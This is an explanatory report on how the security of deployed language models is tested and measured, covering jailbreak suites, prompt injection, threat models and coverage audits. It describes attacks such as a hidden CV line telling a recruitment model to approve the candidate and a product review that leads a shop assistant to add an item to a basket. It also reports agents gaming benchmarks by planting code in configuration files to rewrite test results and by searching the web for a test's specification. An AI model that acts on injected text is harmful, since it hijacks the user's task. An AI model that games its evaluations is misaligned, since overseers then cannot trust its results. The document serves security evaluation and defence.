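# Measuring the Security of a Deployed Language Model: Coverage, Excluded Threats and Reporting

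## Background: how deployed language models are attacked and tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to follow the text it has received. Companies deploy these models as chatbots, coding assistants and customer service agents. Some users, and some writers of the web pages and emails that the models process, want to make them misbehave. Security evaluation tries to measure how well a deployed model withstands their attacks. One common tool is the jailbreak test suite, which runs a set of attacks against the model and reports how often they succeed. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Safeguards are all the measures that protect a model against misuse or attack: refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring and access controls.

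People who buy, regulate or build these systems usually want to know a system's security posture, which is how well the system, in a stated configuration and at a stated time, withstands the attackers it is likely to face. This is broader than what a test suite measures, and how far a suite's result supports a claim about security posture depends a good deal on what the system contains besides the model.

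### The parts of a deployed system

An online shop might offer its customers a support assistant built on a language model, which its developer has trained to refuse some kinds of request. The shop adds a system prompt, which is text that its software places before every customer's message and that might limit the assistant to orders and returns. Separate filters may screen what customers type and what the model writes. When a customer asks about a product, the software may look up the relevant page and paste it into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant may also have tools, which are functions it can trigger through its output, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. User accounts let the shop limit or ban a customer, and monitoring lets its staff notice an attack under way.

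*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved page arrive as a single run of text. Harmful output can also lead to harmful actions if software executes it as a command without checking it first.

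That risk grows with agents, systems that prompt a model repeatedly, carry out the action its output selects and feed the result back in. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components of an agent: the model, a planning module, memory, tools, an interface to other agents, and the runtime software that connects everything. Because an agent has memory, a document it processes today can affect an unrelated session weeks later. Chu also argues, with a proof, that a defence which inspects only one layer of an agent does nothing to detect an attack whose payload is entirely in another. The proof's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and real attacks may well leave traces in several layers. The argument is still a sound caution about testing, since a good result for the filter on customers' messages is no evidence that the agent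 is safe from text in a tool's reply.

### What attackers want

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in 932 security papers by target into four groups, which closely match the misuse, integrity, privacy and availability aims in the NIST taxonomy. The shop's assistant can illustrate each one.

- **Harmful output.** A customer gets the assistant to write an insulting poem about a rival shop, which its rules forbid.
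- **Hijacked actions.** A product review contains text aimed at the assistant. A customer asks for a summary of the reviews, and the assistant puts an unwanted kettle in the customer's basket.
- **Extracted data.** A customer gets the assistant to recite its system prompt, which the shop regards as confidential.
- **Disrupted service.** Text on a web page sends the assistant off on a long and pointless task before it answers. Customers wait, and the shop pays for the computing.

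Output and action can be hard to tell apart, so Iyer and colleagues classify an attack as harmful output if it succeeds through what the model writes, and as hijacking if it needs the system to do something. Testers can judge written output, such as a poem, by reading it, but to judge an action they have to check what the system did, for example by looking in the shopping basket to see whether a kettle was added.

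### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or tool result, divert it from its user's task. Willison (2024), who named the attack, has objected to using the term for jailbreaks. He defines jailbreaking as subverting the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as attacking an application through untrusted text that the application combines with its developer's trusted prompt.

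*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV that directs the model to approve it. The recruiter, who is typing the prompt, is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker. The hidden line asks for nothing that a safety policy would forbid, because approving a CV is an ordinary task for a recruitment tool. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives it no reason to refuse this one.

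The two problems also need different remedies. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce because it only predicts the next fragment of text. The attack may therefore never be fully fixed, so he advises restricting what the system can do once an injection has succeeded. For example, a recruitment tool that can only suggest a score to a human reader is safer than one that sends out invitations, even if both use the same model and are vulnerable to the same injection. Testing the model alone would produce the same result for both tools.

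These terms are still used inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues call the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" for certain attacks by the user, and they note that injected text can itself carry a jailbreak. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of risks, counts input from both users and outside attackers as prompt injection. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list, which ranks prompt injection first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. Jailbreaking has no separate entry. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports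 that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if incident counts alone decided the order. OWASP says that teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases become public. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare.

### Inside a jailbreak test suite

The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a jailbreak test as follows. The test starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse. An attack T transforms P into a new input, T(P), and the model M produces a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether R fulfils P, yes or no. The judge compares R with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of yes answers over many requests.

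Each of these steps involves choices, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) documented theirs in unusual detail in *HarmBench*. They built the suite because papers on automated attacks had been using at least nine different evaluation set-ups, which made the results nearly impossible to compare.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, written by hand from a summary of four AI companies' acceptable use policies. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 concern copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background material and 110 come with an image. HarmBench drops or alters requests that many people might make for good reasons, and aims for a substantial part of the set to go beyond what a search engine already provides. To check this, one author searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three collections. The search found answers to about half of the requests from two older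 collections and to none of the HarmBench requests with background material. The check is rough, with one searcher and only 20 requests per collection, but the gap is wide.

The suite launched with 18 attack methods. Some use the model's internal workings to search automatically for effective text, some have a second language model rewrite the request, and some reuse templates written by people. One of the 18 is a baseline that sends the request unchanged.

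Mazeika and colleagues ran the methods against 33 models and fixed the length of the responses at 512 tokens (fragments of text). Under the scoring rules of earlier papers, a change in response length could move the success rate by up to 30%. For most requests, their judge was a language model they had trained to follow written criteria. It counts a response as a success if the tested model clearly tried to comply, even when the content is wrong, because the aim was to separate a model's willingness from its competence. For copyrighted text, a response counts only if it contains the protected passage.

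Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. Within a family of models, larger ones were no harder to break than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues had trained one model specifically to resist one kind of automated search attack. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against their model and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. Averaged over the larger set of attacks, however, the Llama model was more resistant, so calling either model more secure requires specifying the attacks.

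HarmBench is now a historical example, since its models are long out of date. It also tested models more than products. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, such as refusal training, from system-level ones, such as filters, and their main experiments concentrate on model-level defences. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's main purpose as measuring whether a model refuses harmful requests under attack. That measurement is of limited use when an agent is hijacked and its user has asked for nothing harmful.

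Two other suites from 2024, InjecAgent with 1,054 cases and AgentDojo with 629, address that situation by planting instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Attack research has shifted in the same direction. Iyer and colleagues found that attacks on a model's safety training made up 92% of the distinct attacks published in the second half of 2023 and 74% in the first half of 2026, while hijacking grew from 5% to 16%. A language model did most of the classification, but a human check of 200 classifications found 92% correct and few errors between major categories, so the direction of the shift is probably real. Standard benchmarks have changed more slowly. Older results may not carry over either. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that detectors tested only on chat prompts may meet quite different material once a system retrieves documents or calls tools.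 Evaluations of whole systems now also use hired experts, bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and repeated testing after release.

### The parts of a threat model

Every such test relies on a threat model, even if nobody has written it down. A threat model specifies who attacks, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. Chu describes an attacker by position (an outsider, a legitimate user, or someone in the supply chain), knowledge of the system, goal, and persistence (a single attempt or a long campaign). Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: sending queries, altering documents that the system will retrieve, tampering with training data, and modifying the model itself. The candidate with the doctored CV had only the second kind, which was enough for the attack.

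*DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, has a brief threat model that still makes clear which attacks its results cover. The attacker can only enter text in the user's input box and cannot see the system's internals. An attack counts as successful if the input gets past the defence and the response is harmful. The threat model excludes attacks through images, poisoned training data, and retrieved documents or tools.

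*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adds a distribution over the attacker's goals, which security teams often leave out. This distribution specifies which harmful requests count and in what proportions. Testers can look for vulnerabilities without it, but they need it to report a percentage, because the percentage changes with the mix of requests.

### Finding weaknesses and producing a number

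In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that it traditionally yielded qualitative information, such as which kinds of attack work, and that practitioners increasingly use it to obtain success rates. The two uses conflict because a tester looking for weaknesses follows any promising lead, and one success is enough to show that a weakness exists and needs repair. Successes are therefore concentrated in the areas the tester chose to pursue, and dividing them by the number of attempts gives a rate that mostly reflects those choices.

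To produce a meaningful attack success rate, testers have to choose the requests, the attacks and the rule for success in advance, and keep to them even if they find something more interesting. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive and 40% of those on the old one do, the figures describe those patients, but the claim that the new drug is better is about patients who haven't been treated yet, and it needs further support. Similarly, an attack success rate describes the test that was run, and broader conclusions need further support. The rate is also limited by the list of attacks used, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may understate what attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could do.

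Suppose, then, that a company announces that its assistant has "3% attack success". The figure is invented, but the form is familiar. It leaves at least these questions open:

- Is it 3% of requests, of attempts or of whole conversations?
- Who chose the harmful requests, and do they resemble what real attackers would ask for?
- Which kinds of attack did the testers use, and could they revise an attack after it failed?
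- How many tries did each request get, and how much time, skill and money stood behind them?
- Who or what judged the responses, and how often was that judgement wrong?
- Did the successful attacks yield anything useful to an attacker?
- Do the successes have a technique in common that would open up other requests too?
- Did the testers attack the bare model, or the product with its filters, tools and accounts in place?
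- Did anyone try prompt injection, data extraction or disruption of the service?
- Has the system changed since the test?
- If a competitor reports 6%, is its system less secure?

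## What security posture means and whether it can be measured

Security posture describes a whole deployed system, so the online shop's posture depends on its model, filters, customer accounts and refund tool. It also depends on who tries to misuse the system. The shop's assistant will meet far more bored customers and small-time fraudsters than intelligence services, and a defence that stops the fraudsters may not delay an intelligence service for long.

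Posture can also decline while the system stays the same, because attackers keep learning. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) reports an argument by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Defenders therefore have to keep finding and patching weaknesses, with the goal of reaching an equilibrium in which new exploits take a lot of effort and resources to find. On this view, posture is a matter of degree, and it improves as attacks become harder and require more resources.

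### Four things people mistake for posture

The most common substitute is robustness to one set of attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models for universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Attacks designed by an experienced red-teamer included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 but none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), the newer model was about as vulnerable as the old one or more so, so anyone who had tested only biology would have reported a large improvement and missed this.

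A model's skill at cybersecurity tasks is also distinct from its own security. The Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tests whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe, using 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages. A high score is evidence that the model reviews code well, but it might still obey an instruction that an attacker left in a code comment, and the attacker could then use its skill. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, found no benchmark that tests whether an agent is both effective at security tasks and safe to deploy, although practitioners need to know both.

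General safety covers harm from any cause, including harm that involves no attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences against unsafe behaviour by the models. The company was worried about the risks of developing and testing them internally. Measuring how well its public chatbot resists malicious users would not have revealed those risks. A model can also behave safely in other respects and still be insecure. The recruitment tool in David C's example could be polite, honest and unwilling to help with anything dangerous, and still approve the candidate who hid a line in a CV.

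Compliance with a checklist is the hardest of the four to keep separate, because the people who write checklists also use the word "posture". The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from SANS, a security training organisation, rates the maturity of an organisation's "AI security posture" from 15 questions in about ten minutes. It has five stages, from Unaware to Optimizing, and sensibly guards against wishful answers by capping claims without documentary evidence at the second stage. But the online shop could document everything and reach the top stage while its assistant still followed an instruction in a product review to put an unwanted kettle in a customer's basket. A two-person shop with no documents would be immune to that attack if its assistant had no access to the basket.

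### The argument that AI has no security meter

BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that no instrument will give a reading of how secure an AI system is. BIML is the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia. Its co-founder Gary McGraw, who has worked on software security since the 1990s, wrote the paper with Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. The argument has three premises:

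1. Security is an emergent property of a whole system.
2. Benchmarks measure narrow performance, and their own publication often contaminates them.
3. Software security faced the same difficulty and moved, over 30 years, from penetration testing through the analysis of code and design to process standards.

BIML concludes that organisations should manage risk through good assurance processes and stay vigilant, since they will not get a meter whatever they do.

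The premise that security is a property of whole systems is the best supported. David C's two recruitment tools use the same model but differ greatly in what an attacker can achieve. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent testing failures at leading AI companies on faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented. If that is right, the decisive weakness was in the test environments, and testing the model alone could not have found it.

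Security can be a property of the whole product and still be measurable. Fuel consumption is a property of a whole car, and people measure it by driving the car. Testers can likewise attack a finished product with all its parts in place. Timm and colleagues partly did this. They reached each model through its developer's public interface, where developers usually run defences beyond the model's own training, but they connected no tools and ran no agents. Adding up scores for separate components would not measure the security of the whole product.

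A more important difference from cars is that attackers search for the inputs on which a system does worst, so its average performance on typical inputs may be a poor guide to what they will find. Average fuel consumption over typical journeys is informative because nobody designs roads to make a particular car burn as much fuel as possible.

BIML's main evidence that benchmarks are narrow is research from UC Berkeley in which a system got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe similar cases. In one audit, agents rewrote test results by planting code in configuration files. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognise the test and searched the web for its specification. Benchmarks also go out of date. Researchers kept using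 intrusion detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, though the data were obsolete within two years.

These are serious faults, but most of the evidence concerns tests of skill. An agent can cheat on a skill test because it works in the same environment that holds the answers or the scoring program. In a chat-based jailbreak test, the model only replies to messages, and a judge elsewhere scores the replies. Contamination does affect jailbreak tests, because a developer can patch the exact prompts in a public suite without fixing the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they rebuilt published techniques in new forms.

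Their results also give some reason to think that a low-effort test can help predict how a model will fare against attacks outside the test's own list. They built 1,000 attacks by combining 67 techniques at random, and had the red-teamer design another 500 from the same techniques. For the two models with universal jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they compared how often each group of attacks succeeded in each domain. Over the ten pairs of model and domain, the rank correlation between the two groups' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The red-teamer had mostly found more effective ways to exploit weaknesses that the random attacks had already exposed.

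That counts against a sweeping version of BIML's premise. However, the result comes from two models and one expert, and both groups of attacks came from the same pool of techniques, so the agreement may not extend to other kinds of attack. The expert also found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did. Random search was a good guide to where the weaknesses were, but not to how many a skilled attacker would find. A meter would have to measure both accurately.

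BIML compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the field concentrated on one common programming error, the buffer overflow, and on penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a finished system. Security engineers later added methods that examine a system from the inside, and each has at least a partial counterpart in AI.

| Method in software security | What the analyst examines | Nearest counterpart for AI |
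|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | The running system, from outside | Red teaming |
| Code analysis | The program's source code | None for the model itself, since nobody can read its weights line by line; ordinary code analysis for the software around it |
| Architectural risk analysis | The design and its weak points | Catalogues of risks in the design of AI systems |
| Process standards | What an organisation does to build secure software | AI security maturity models |

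BIML has worked on the design stage. It published a list of 78 risks in machine learning systems in 2020 and later a list of 81 risks in large language models, which McGraw discusses in the interview *Security Risks of Using Large Language Models* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024). Several process standards for AI appeared in May and June 2026. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) lists maturity models from SANS, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, and one from Accenture and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

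BIML holds up the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, as the precedent. McGraw, Chess and their colleague Sammy Migues developed it from interviews they held in 2008 with executives in charge of nine software security programmes, as McGraw and Chess describe in *The Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The latest edition, from the security company Black Duck, records 128 activities across more than 100 firms. Assessors still collect the data by interview. A firm can use the model to compare its activities with those of other firms.

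BSIMM is therefore an odd place to end a history of measuring security. SAFECode, an industry group with its own prescriptive guidance, pointed out after the third edition that BSIMM makes no judgements and does not weigh which practices are more effective. McGraw agrees that it reflects practice and is not a "how to" guide. A firm could carry out most of the 128 activities and still ship a product that the first competent attacker could break, so completing them, like completing a checklist, does not establish a good security posture. The move from testing to process standards replaced the hard question of whether the product is secure with the easier question of how the firm works.

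The change may still have been wise, and Thallam's account suggests that neglecting old standards does real harm. But the older methods remained in use, and McGraw himself kept penetration testing among the seven practices he recommended for software. BIML says a similar change will "probably" work for AI, which seems about right because no one has shown much about which practices make AI products harder to break.

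The three premises together make a good case against reading a benchmark score as a measure of posture. They are much weaker support for the claim that tests are uninformative, and McGraw's earlier work gives a more useful account of what tests can do.

### A minimum standard without a meter

CITP's *Software Security*, an excerpt from McGraw's 2006 book posted on a Princeton University blog, calls automated security testing tools "badness-ometers", a word he had already used in Network Magazine (2004). Their readings run from "deep trouble" to "who knows", and none means "secure". A program that fails a handful of ready-made tests needs serious work, but passing them doesn't show that it is secure. McGraw still thought such tools were useful for buying software, because a buyer can use simple tests as a low bar and reject any product that fails them.

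The Minimal Standard that Timm and colleagues wrote for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, applies much the same idea to jailbreaks. It requires a model to be protected against readily accessible attacks by the kinds of defences that other developers have described publicly and already use. The attacks are combinations of the 67 techniques, most of which come from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The requests made in these attacks concern mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks.

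A model that fails has a known weakness, because the testers have a working attack. Comparison with other models shows that the weakness is also avoidable. In the same tests, testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If every model had failed, the result might only have meant that nobody yet knew how to stop these attacks.

Timm and colleagues add that companies have put most of their safeguarding effort into biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model with weak defences there is probably weak elsewhere. This is plausible, but strong defences in the areas that matter most to a developer are little evidence of strong defences in the areas it has neglected.

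Timm and colleagues stress that passing the standard guarantees nothing. The standard omits other kinds of jailbreak (including those that adapt to a target's responses), other kinds of harm, and every failure that isn't misuse. It does not cover prompt injection against the shop's customers at all.

A failure is also limited as evidence. It applies to the configuration the testers attacked, and a company that builds a product on the same model may have added a filter that blocks the attack or removed one that helped. Timm and colleagues also did not directly check whether the answers were accurate or would have made an attacker more capable. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that would assess a jailbreak's outcomes and impact.

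### Why a break proves more than a failed attack

A system is secure if no attack available to its likely attackers would work. One successful attack is enough to show that a system can be broken, but failed attacks can't prove that a language model is secure, because testers can never try every possible attack.

The numbers from the FAR.AI test give a sense of the gap. The 67 techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, of which Timm and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random. Suppose that a fraction p of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks against some model. If the sample is an even one, the chance that it contains none of them is

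(1 − p)^1000.

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model with no universal jailbreaks in the sample could therefore still have a p of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Out of 100 million attacks, that would be 300,000 that work. An attacker needs only one of them and will not search at random. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks built from techniques outside the 67.

Judging errors make the evidence even more lopsided. Timm and colleagues used automated judges and checked them against human labels on 600 responses. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks as successes, and 7.6% in chemistry, the worst domain. They missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% in biology. A universal jailbreak has to succeed on 54 of a domain's 72 requests. If errors are spread evenly, an attack that never works in chemistry would score about 5 out of 72, far below the threshold,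 while an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48 and not count as universal. The misses may well cluster among borderline answers, which would make the problem smaller, but a report that an attack succeeded is still clearly more trustworthy than a report that none did.

A pass is hard to establish even by the standard's own criteria, because it requires that no "known or readily discoverable" instance of the listed jailbreaks works reliably. That requirement covers a vast number of untested combinations, so Timm and colleagues write that the safeguards of the two strongest models "did not fail in testing here".

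The value of a pass depends on how likely a weak system would have been to fail, so McGraw goes too far in suggesting that a pass is worth nothing beyond itself. When he made a similar argument about penetration testing, Nash (2006), in *ddj*, replied on a programmers' mailing list that testers can never try every attack, but that good ones follow the latest techniques closely and so cover the relevant attacks quite well. The FAR.AI result carries some weight because the same procedure found dozens of universal jailbreaks in other companies' models. It is reasonable to believe that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted common, fixed jailbreaks in those five domains better than their rivals did in July 2026. The pass is no evidence of resistance to kinds of attack that the test could not have detected, because a weak system would have passed as easily as a strong one.

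A measure of posture would need to close that gap, or at least make its size plain. That means settling much of what the invented "3% attack success" figure left open:

- Which classes of attack did the testers try?
- Which did they leave out, on purpose or by oversight?
- Which attackers did they imitate?
- How much effort did they spend?
- What could an attacker have done with each success?
- Which configuration did they attack?
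- When did they attack it?

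## Coverage: which attack classes a set of tests reaches

Coverage is the share of a stated list or grid of attack classes that a set of tests reaches. Readers need this figure because a list of the classes tested doesn't show how much was left out. The choice of list or grid sets the denominator, so it can change the result as much as the tests do.

### Choosing a denominator

Nobody has a complete list of attacks on language models, so evaluators measure coverage against a list they choose. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten risks. The study's 17 attack probes reach five of the ten categories, or 50% coverage. The other five, which include supply chain weaknesses and poisoned training data, arise in parts of an application that the study's simple test servers lacked.

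A second list gives a much higher figure, 90%. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 40 benchmarks with ten categories of risk from the research literature. At least one benchmark concentrates on each of nine categories. The exception is robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. The list also includes failures without an attacker, such as an agent emailing the wrong person, so the 90% covers more than security.

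Iyer and colleagues, whose survey of 932 papers supplied the four attacker aims used earlier, made a grid of 24 cells and found that well-known public suites reach six of them, or 25%. These three percentages can all be correct, because they compare different tests with different lists, and a suite's score drops only when it misses an attack on the list used. For example, a suite that doesn't test for poisoned training data scores lower on OWASP's list but not on the grid, which covers only attacks on a model already in use.

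### How the audit built its grid

The May 2026 audit began with a database of security papers maintained by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Iyer and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every named attack from each paper, along with a description and whether the paper had introduced the attack. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 attack groups by standardising the names.

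They then matched the groups to a taxonomy, a branching classification whose end points, or leaves, are specific types of attack. They matched by exact name first, then by similar name, and finally used the language model again to match by meaning. They placed 2,360 groups and dropped the other 161 after reviewing them by hand. Papers in the collection describe attacks for 401 of the taxonomy's 507 leaves, and the other 106 leaves come from threat modelling.

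The last step was to place each leaf in the grid. The rows are the attacker's four aims: harmful output, hijacked actions, extracted data and disrupted service. They draw on STRIDE, a checklist software engineers use to consider six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Extracted data and disrupted service match STRIDE categories closely. The fit is looser elsewhere, since harmful output doesn't clearly belong to any of the six categories and repudiation has no row of its own. Still, STRIDE is older than language models, so a grid that draws on it can reveal threats that researchers in this field have neglected.

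The six columns are techniques, which Iyer and colleagues define by the defence that would stop them:

- **Instructional.** The attacker gives commands that compete with the developer's. A model that always ranked its instructions correctly would resist.
- **Persuasion.** The attacker uses deception or social pressure. Safety training that withstood manipulation would be enough.
- **Obfuscation.** The attacker disguises the request. The remedy is a model that can decode any disguise.
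- **Cross-modal.** The attack comes through an image, audio or video, and safeguards that worked equally well in every medium would catch it.
- **Indirect injection.** The attack is in outside data, such as a web page. A model would have to keep the authority of its developer, its user and that data perfectly separate.
- **Model internals.** The attacker probes or interferes with the model's inner workings or the machinery around it, so the defence has to be in the system's architecture.

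A human check of 200 of the pipeline's classifications found 92% correct. Twelve of the 16 errors were in the right branch but had the wrong leaf. Accuracy was lowest for attacks that extract data, with 11 of 15 classified correctly. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the same 200 attacks, it chose the same row as the pipeline 94.5% of the time, the same cell 80.5% and the same leaf 63%.

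To estimate how many attacks the extraction step had missed, an expert read 13 papers and counted 85 attacks. The pipeline had found 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%, and had listed none that were not in the papers. The nine it missed were all lesser-known. For eight of the papers, the expert checked the model's output instead of starting fresh, which may have made omissions harder to notice.

An independent survey cites 26 papers within the audit's scope, but the collection has only eight of them. The taxonomy already included every technique from the other 18, because papers in the collection also discuss those techniques. The list of attack types is therefore probably more complete than the list of papers.

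### Six cells of 24, or 80% of the leaves

Iyer and colleagues mapped test suites onto the grid by reading the suites' documentation, so mistakes in extracting attacks from the literature have little effect on the count of cells. They concentrated on three suites. HarmBench sends harmful requests to a model. *InjecAgent* (2024) combines 17 ordinary user tasks with 62 attacks hidden in tool results. Thirty of these attacks harm the user directly, and 32 steal data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) hides similar attacks in a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank.

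| Attacker's aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | None; no leaves | None |
| Hijacked actions | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None; no leaves |
| Extracted data | None | None | None | None; no leaves | InjecAgent, AgentDojo; no leaves | None |
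| Disrupted service | None | None | None | None; no leaves | None | None |

"Partial" means a suite has one to four methods for the cell and does not concentrate on it. Three other suites (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells, because they test only persuasion and obfuscation aimed at harmful output.

Any coverage figure from such a grid has the form

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

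where cᵢ is 1 if the tests reach cell i and 0 if they don't, and wᵢ is the weight of that cell. Giving every cell a weight of 1 yields 6/24, or 25%. Without the two partial cells it is 4/24, or 17%.

The alternative is to weight each cell by its number of leaves. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 of the 507 leaves, or 72%. Hijacking through indirect injection adds roughly 40 more, which brings the total to about 80%, more than three times the earlier figure for the same tests.

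Leaf weighting assumes that a class of attack matters in proportion to how finely researchers have divided it. The harmful output row has 74% of the leaves, largely because jailbreaks have attracted so much research. Iyer and colleagues reject this weighting for that reason, and they are right that a company facing attacks that run up its computing bill gains nothing from another jailbreak test.

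Their preferred weighting has a similar weakness. It gives every cell equal weight, so hijacking an agent through an image counts as much as hijacking it through a web page. The result also depends on how finely techniques and aims are divided. The same suites would reach three of the four aims (75%) if the six techniques were merged into one column, and five of the six techniques (83%) if the aims were merged into one row.

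Neither weighting uses data on attacks against real systems. For a claim about security posture, the weights should reflect the attackers a particular system is likely to face and the damage they could do. The online shop's assistant reads only text, so the shop could drop the cross-modal column. The suites reach five of the remaining 20 cells, so coverage would stay at 25%. The shop might also want to drop the model internals column, since its customers can't access the model's weights. Coverage would then rise to 31%. But Iyer and colleagues count only six leaves that require access to weights or hardware, and researchers have manipulated the routing of queries between models through ordinary input. Dropping the column would therefore exclude some attacks that customers could attempt.

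The grid is more useful for showing which attack classes the tests reach than for calculating a coverage percentage. The row for disrupted service stays empty for these suites however the techniques are merged. The grid also keeps different kinds of results separate. *MechAudit-40* (2026) warns that combining bypassed refusals with unauthorised tool calls or poisoned retrieval "corrupts evaluation denominators", because they are failures of different security properties.

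### How well the audit holds up

The two agent suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, reach exactly the same two cells, so researchers can use one to check the other's results for a class of attack. HarmBench shares no cells with either. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main suites have no cells in common, but they overlook the overlap between the agent suites.

One of those two cells, extracting data through indirect injection, is also among the five with no leaves, so the taxonomy lists nothing to test in a cell that the suites "fully" cover. The audit's appendices suggest that this happened because the team assigned attacks to cells in two different ways. It matched each HarmBench method to a leaf and used that leaf's cell. The agent suites' attacks had no individual leaves, so the team placed them by the attacker's goal and put data theft in the row for extracted data. Leaves for similar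 attacks probably ended up under hijacking, since an agent that emails data to an attacker has also taken an unauthorised action. The two human annotators disagreed about a case of this kind.

*InjecAgent* contains 1,054 cases, of which 544 (32 × 17) are attempts to steal data, so the cell is not empty in practice. Reclassifying the data-stealing attacks in both agent suites as hijacking would reduce coverage from six cells to five.

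The other four empty cells need similar care, because a cell with no leaves may still have known attacks. Iyer and colleagues report that their papers describe attacks that disrupt service through images or video, but the classification put these in neighbouring cells. They also mention demonstrated attacks that use injected text to obtain harmful output, usually with added persuasion or disguise. If all five empty cells are excluded, the suites reach five of 19, or 26%. The headline figure therefore still holds, although the count behind it is slightly inconsistent.

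The audit slightly overstates HarmBench's coverage of the instructional column. It bases the partial rating on three methods, one of which is the baseline that sends a harmful request unchanged, which is hardly an attack technique. The audit may also understate cross-modal coverage, because it classifies an image-based search attack as obfuscation. If that attack were counted as cross-modal, along with HarmBench's 110 requests that come with images, the cross-modal cell could reasonably be rated as full coverage.

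A larger problem is the choice of suites. Examining more suites can only add to the cells covered, so at least six cells are covered and at most 18 are not. Iyer and colleagues state the reverse, saying that "at least" 18 cells lack any standardised evaluation and calling this a lower bound on the gap. Private test suites, which the audit did not examine, could cover more cells, though outsiders could not check them.

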